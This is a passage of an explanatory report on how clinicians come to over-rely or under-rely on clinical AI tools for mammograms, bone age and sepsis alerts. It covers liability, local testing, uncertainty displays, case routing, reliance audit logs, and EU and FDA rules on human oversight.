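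The AMA's October framework for AI that performs clinical functions offers a possible compromise, though it isn't binding. It assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Under that principle, a radiologist who could easily have caught an error would keep some responsibility, while a vendor that hid a known weakness would take on more.

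A 2026 California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). Such a law could protect a doctor from an employer who insists on following the tool, but it leaves open how a jury should treat a doctor who rejected a correct warning.

The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure could help doctors even without a liability shield, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. Doctors would also still have a reason to check the AI's output, because they would remain liable for careless decisions.

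## What keeps trust in line with a tool's accuracy?

The threat of a lawsuit makes radiologists more likely to accept an AI tool's marks, whether the marks are true or false. To bring trust into line with accuracy, a hospital has to get clinicians to accept more of the tool's correct results without accepting more of its wrong ones. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but most have rarely been tested directly with clinicians.

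### Testing the tool on local patients

A hospital can run a tool on past cases, or run it for a few months without showing clinicians its results, and compare those results with what happened to the patients. Clinicians then learn how accurate the tool is on their own scanners and patients.

The effort needed to test a tool depends mainly on how common the disease is. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 138 patients with the disease (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05²). If 6.6% of admissions involve sepsis, as at Michigan Medicine, that takes about 2,100 admissions. If seven women in 1,000 have breast cancer, it takes nearly 20,000 mammograms, and the hospital must also wait a long time for the cancers that everyone missed at first to be found. Bone age tools take much less effort to test. If the gaps between the tool and the department's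 readers have a standard deviation of seven months, 200 X-rays are enough to measure a consistent bias to within about a month.

The evidence that local testing improves reliance is indirect. Urbanside's managers lost confidence in published scores after their own trials, but this doesn't show that radiologists handled doubtful cases differently.

### Error rates for the case at hand

A tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy for a particular patient. For a four-year-old with a hormone disorder, a department could instead show the tool's usual error in such children beside the bone-age estimate. But narrow groups contain few patients. If a tool was right in 32 of 40 similar cases, its true accuracy in such cases could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

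The most useful rate may be how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the clinician. Reader A's AI was right on 85 of 100 images, but on only 20 of the 30 where the two disagreed. Reader A needs the second figure when deciding whether to switch to the AI's answer. That figure already accounts for the evidence that reader and tool share, which Agarwal's radiologists seem to have counted twice. Those radiologists had general information about their AI's accuracy, and it was not enough. It is not known whether a rate for disagreements would have helped them.

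### Showing the tool's uncertainty

A tool can also show how uncertain it is about each result. One measure is entropy. If p is the tool's probability of cancer, then:

uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The result is 1 when p is 50%, 0.47 when p is 10% or 90%, and 0.08 when p is 1% or 99%. The formula uses only p, so any error in p carries over into the result. A tool that gives a 1% probability to patients of whom 10% have cancer will look very certain about all of them.

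Some AI models express far more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. A confident correct answer earns points, a confident error loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model scored 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had answered less often. Most hospital image tools are more specialised than these models, but their stated confidence needs the same kind of check before clinicians see it.

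At the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, researchers presented a display that sorts mammograms into three zones. In the "rule-in" zone the AI's positive result is reliable, in the "rule-out" zone its negative result is, and in the "uncertain" zone radiologists should use their own judgment. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these results, including the negative predictive value, the share of "normal" readings that are truly normal:

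| | Unassisted | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 93% (summary) or 95% (text) |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Specificity, positive predictive value and AUROC did not differ significantly. These figures were compared with unassisted reading, so they seem to measure radiologists' accuracy and not only the tool's output, but they do not measure how much radiologists relied on the tool. Hall does not report how often radiologists followed the AI in the two reliable zones or overrode it, or how many radiologists or mammograms were involved. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger reader studies are needed.

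The test set must also have contained far more cancers than a screening clinic sees. If seven women in 1,000 have cancer, calling every mammogram normal would give a negative predictive value of 99.3%, so 94.6% should not be expected in ordinary screening.

Uncertainty zones don't help when a tool's prediction is wrong but counts as certain. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening* includes the mammogram of a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer. An AI model would not have recalled her for more tests, and its prediction counted as certain. The first radiologist also missed the cancer, but the second caught it.

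### Committing to a judgment first

A clinician who records a judgment before seeing the AI result has an independent opinion to compare with it. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this step reduced over-reliance without reducing accuracy. In the Milan mammogram experiment, however, radiologists often gave up a correct first judgment.

Karraz and Shahin argue that asking clinicians to record their own judgment before seeing a tool's recommendation can't help when the tool flags nothing, because no recommendation prompts them to do it. That is true of sepsis alerts, as nobody asks a nurse to record a judgment on every patient whose score stays low. The argument is less convincing for images, because if radiologists must save a reading of every image before any AI result opens, they do so without knowing whether the tool has flagged anything. They could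 still delete a finding afterwards because the tool didn't mark it.

The main drawback of reading a scan before seeing the tool's result is the extra time. Ten extra seconds per mammogram add 17 minutes to a day with 100 patients. This step also conflicts with using AI to move urgent scans up the queue, because a radiologist who sees a scan at the top of the list already knows the tool flagged it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) raises this problem for trainees, who lose the chance to look at the scan with an open mind. The same review describes a hospital where reordering the queue cut the average wait for a report on a blood clot in the lung from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. For an emergency like that, a department might reasonably choose the faster report over the independent reading.

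### Practice on failures, and news of outcomes

Some of a tool's errors follow a pattern, and clinicians can learn it by practising on cases the tool got wrong. The practice set should include abnormalities that the tool left unmarked or rated too low. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, experts in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment were as susceptible as everyone else to being misled when the AI wrongly downgraded a correct finding.

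Training of this kind can make clinicians too suspicious, because the practice cases contain far more errors than clinicians see in daily work. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, and trained clinicians reject 80% of its wrong results but also 10% of its right ones. Of those 100 results, they will reject four wrong ones and nine or ten right ones. Clinicians therefore need to know the tool's usual error rate as well as what its errors look like.

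Telling users the outcomes lets them correct their trust as they work. The closest test of this is an experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, in which repeated errors had no consistent effect on trust. Everyone received feedback after each case, so the effect of the feedback can't be isolated.

Feedback in real hospitals is also much slower and patchier. Staff usually know within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a missed breast cancer may take a year or more to appear, and no later outcome shows whether a bone age estimate was right. Hospitals tend to investigate the marks that radiologists accept but not the ones they reject. Unless someone follows up a sample of the rejected marks, radiologists will hear about their unnecessary biopsies but seldom about the cancers they dismissed.

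Feedback should cover all the alerts that clinicians dismissed in a period, not just the memorable ones. If one patient develops sepsis after a dismissed alert, the ward's staff could easily start accepting every alert, even if most of their dismissals were right.

### Who should read which cases?

Hospitals can use AI selectively, sending some cases to the AI alone, some to a clinician who never sees the AI result, and some to both. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky study how to divide cases this way in a 2025 working paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They use what economists call a "sufficient-statistic" approach, estimating the few quantities that the choice depends on without fully modeling how people think.

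For X-rays, a hospital could measure how accurate each arrangement is at each level of the AI's prediction. This invented example covers 1,000 X-rays:

| AI's probability of disease | X-rays | Correct: radiologist alone | Correct: AI alone | Correct: radiologist sees AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 600 | 570 | 588 | 582 |
| Intermediate | 300 | 240 | 195 | 222 |
| High | 100 | 80 | 88 | 90 |
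| Total | 1,000 | 890 | 871 | 894 |

Showing every result to the radiologist gives 894 correct answers. Choosing the best arrangement in each row gives 918 (588 + 240 + 90). Hiding the intermediate results provides 18 of the 24 extra correct answers without letting the AI decide anything alone. The pattern in the first two rows resembles the one in Agarwal's earlier experiment.

The totals don't separate missed diseases from false alarms, so the AI's errors in the first row could do more harm than the radiologist's even though there are fewer of them. When the AI treats an X-ray as normal, all 12 of its errors are missed diseases. The radiologist's 18 errors on the same X-rays might be mostly false alarms, which usually do less harm.

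Using the AI selectively works better than showing its results in every case when clinicians misuse those results in cases the hospital can identify in advance. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a related result mathematically. A person who perfectly combined their own evidence with the AI's would always do better than the AI alone. But if people double-count the evidence they share with the AI, the AI does better alone once it is accurate enough. If they share most of their evidence, the AI only has to be more accurate than the person, but if they share less, it has to be more accurate by some margin.

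Breast screening offers the most practical experience, because in many European programmes two radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers have studied several ways to give AI part of this work:

- **AI decides when it is confident.** Dutch researchers applied this rule to more than 40,000 past examinations. Radiologists' workload fell by 38% with no change in recalls or cancers detected, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Two radiologists would still have read the other 61.9%.
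- **AI replaces the second reader when it agrees with the first.** In a simulation with over 280,000 mammograms, described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, this removed up to 87% of second human readings while maintaining screening performance.
- **AI checks after both radiologists.** If neither radiologist wants to recall a woman but the AI flags her mammogram, another reader decides. In routine use, this found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women with few extra recalls.

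The first two designs save work, while the third adds work to find more cancers. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography Practical Applications* quotes the Dutch researchers' suggestion that their rule could be improved by letting the AI decide alone only when it is certain and rates cancer as unlikely. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* notes that the Dutch data came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. Reanalysing old readings also can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew they were seeing only the harder cases.

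The second design needs a first reader who can't see the AI result. If the reader follows the AI, their agreement doesn't check its result, but the case still goes without a second human reading. Even an independent reader will make some of the same mistakes as the AI, and no one else will look at those cases.

A randomised trial of 105,934 women compared AI-supported mammography screening with ordinary double reading. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, as the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial compared whole screening programmes,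 so these figures can't be credited to any one feature of the AI support.

### Keeping a log of reliance

To monitor reliance, a hospital needs four entries for each case: the clinician's first judgment, the AI output, the final judgment and the later outcome. This invented log covers eight chest X-rays:

| Case | First judgment | AI output | Final judgment | Later outcome | Response to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
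| 1 | Normal | Nodule | Nodule | Cancer | Accepted, rightly |
| 2 | Normal | Nodule | Normal | Healthy | Overrode, rightly |
| 3 | Nodule | Normal | Normal | Cancer | Accepted, wrongly |
| 4 | Nodule | Normal | Nodule | Cancer | Overrode, rightly |
| 5 | Normal | Nodule | Normal | Cancer | Overrode, wrongly |
| 6 | Nodule | Nodule | Nodule | Cancer | No conflict |
| 7 | Normal | Normal | Normal | Cancer | No conflict, both wrong |
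| 8 | Normal | Nodule | Nodule | Harmless scar | Accepted, wrongly |

The final report agrees with the AI in five of the eight cases, but we can learn almost nothing from that count. Audits show that the radiologist was right in two of three overrides but only one of three acceptances, and so should be slower to switch to the AI's answer. The log also gives the two rates of appropriate reliance, since it shows that the radiologist accepted right advice in one of two cases and resisted wrong advice in two of four.

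Without the column for the radiologist's first judgment, cases 3 and 7 look identical. But in case 3 the AI led the radiologist to drop a correct finding, while in case 7 both missed the cancer. Auditors also need to sample cases where the radiologist and the AI agreed from the start, since a review of disagreements would never include case 7.

Real audits need far more cases. The AI result should also stay locked until the radiologist has saved a first reading, because busy radiologists may otherwise look at the AI's answer first and enter it as their own. A saved first reading can also help or harm a radiologist in court, so staff will want to know who can see it.

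Clinicians don't record their own judgment before a sepsis alert arrives. The closest substitute is whether staff had already ordered cultures or antibiotics, which at least separates alerts that could have changed care from those that came too late.

### What regulators require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices. The supplier must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The supplier must also enable them to interpret the system's output, override it, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias, in activeMind.legal's wording.

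Awareness alone is a weak remedy. A supplier could arguably meet the awareness part of the duty with a warning in the manual, and Article 14's list does not require anyone to measure how often clinicians accept wrong results. But suppliers can also specify oversight measures for the hospital to carry out, which could include locked first readings or a log.

The EU delayed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* says the regulation removed AI in machinery from the high-risk rules but kept medical devices in them. The duties could still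 be reduced, because the European Commission must specify which requirements may be limited for AI in regulated products, and under what conditions, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains which software for clinicians doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA suggests telling them in plain language how the developers built and tested the software, which patients the data came from, and whether any of the current patient's data are missing.

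The FDA's guidance describes a hypothetical tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but clinicians can't see which inputs it used, how the cases varied between sites or what drove the recommendation. The FDA would therefore regulate it as a device.

The FDA still treats software that analyses medical images, including tools for mammograms and bone age, as a medical device. It treats software that raises sepsis alarms the same way. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because clinicians have too little time to consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. Responding to a sepsis alarm clearly does, but a developer whose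 software advises on fluids for the next four hours would have to guess.
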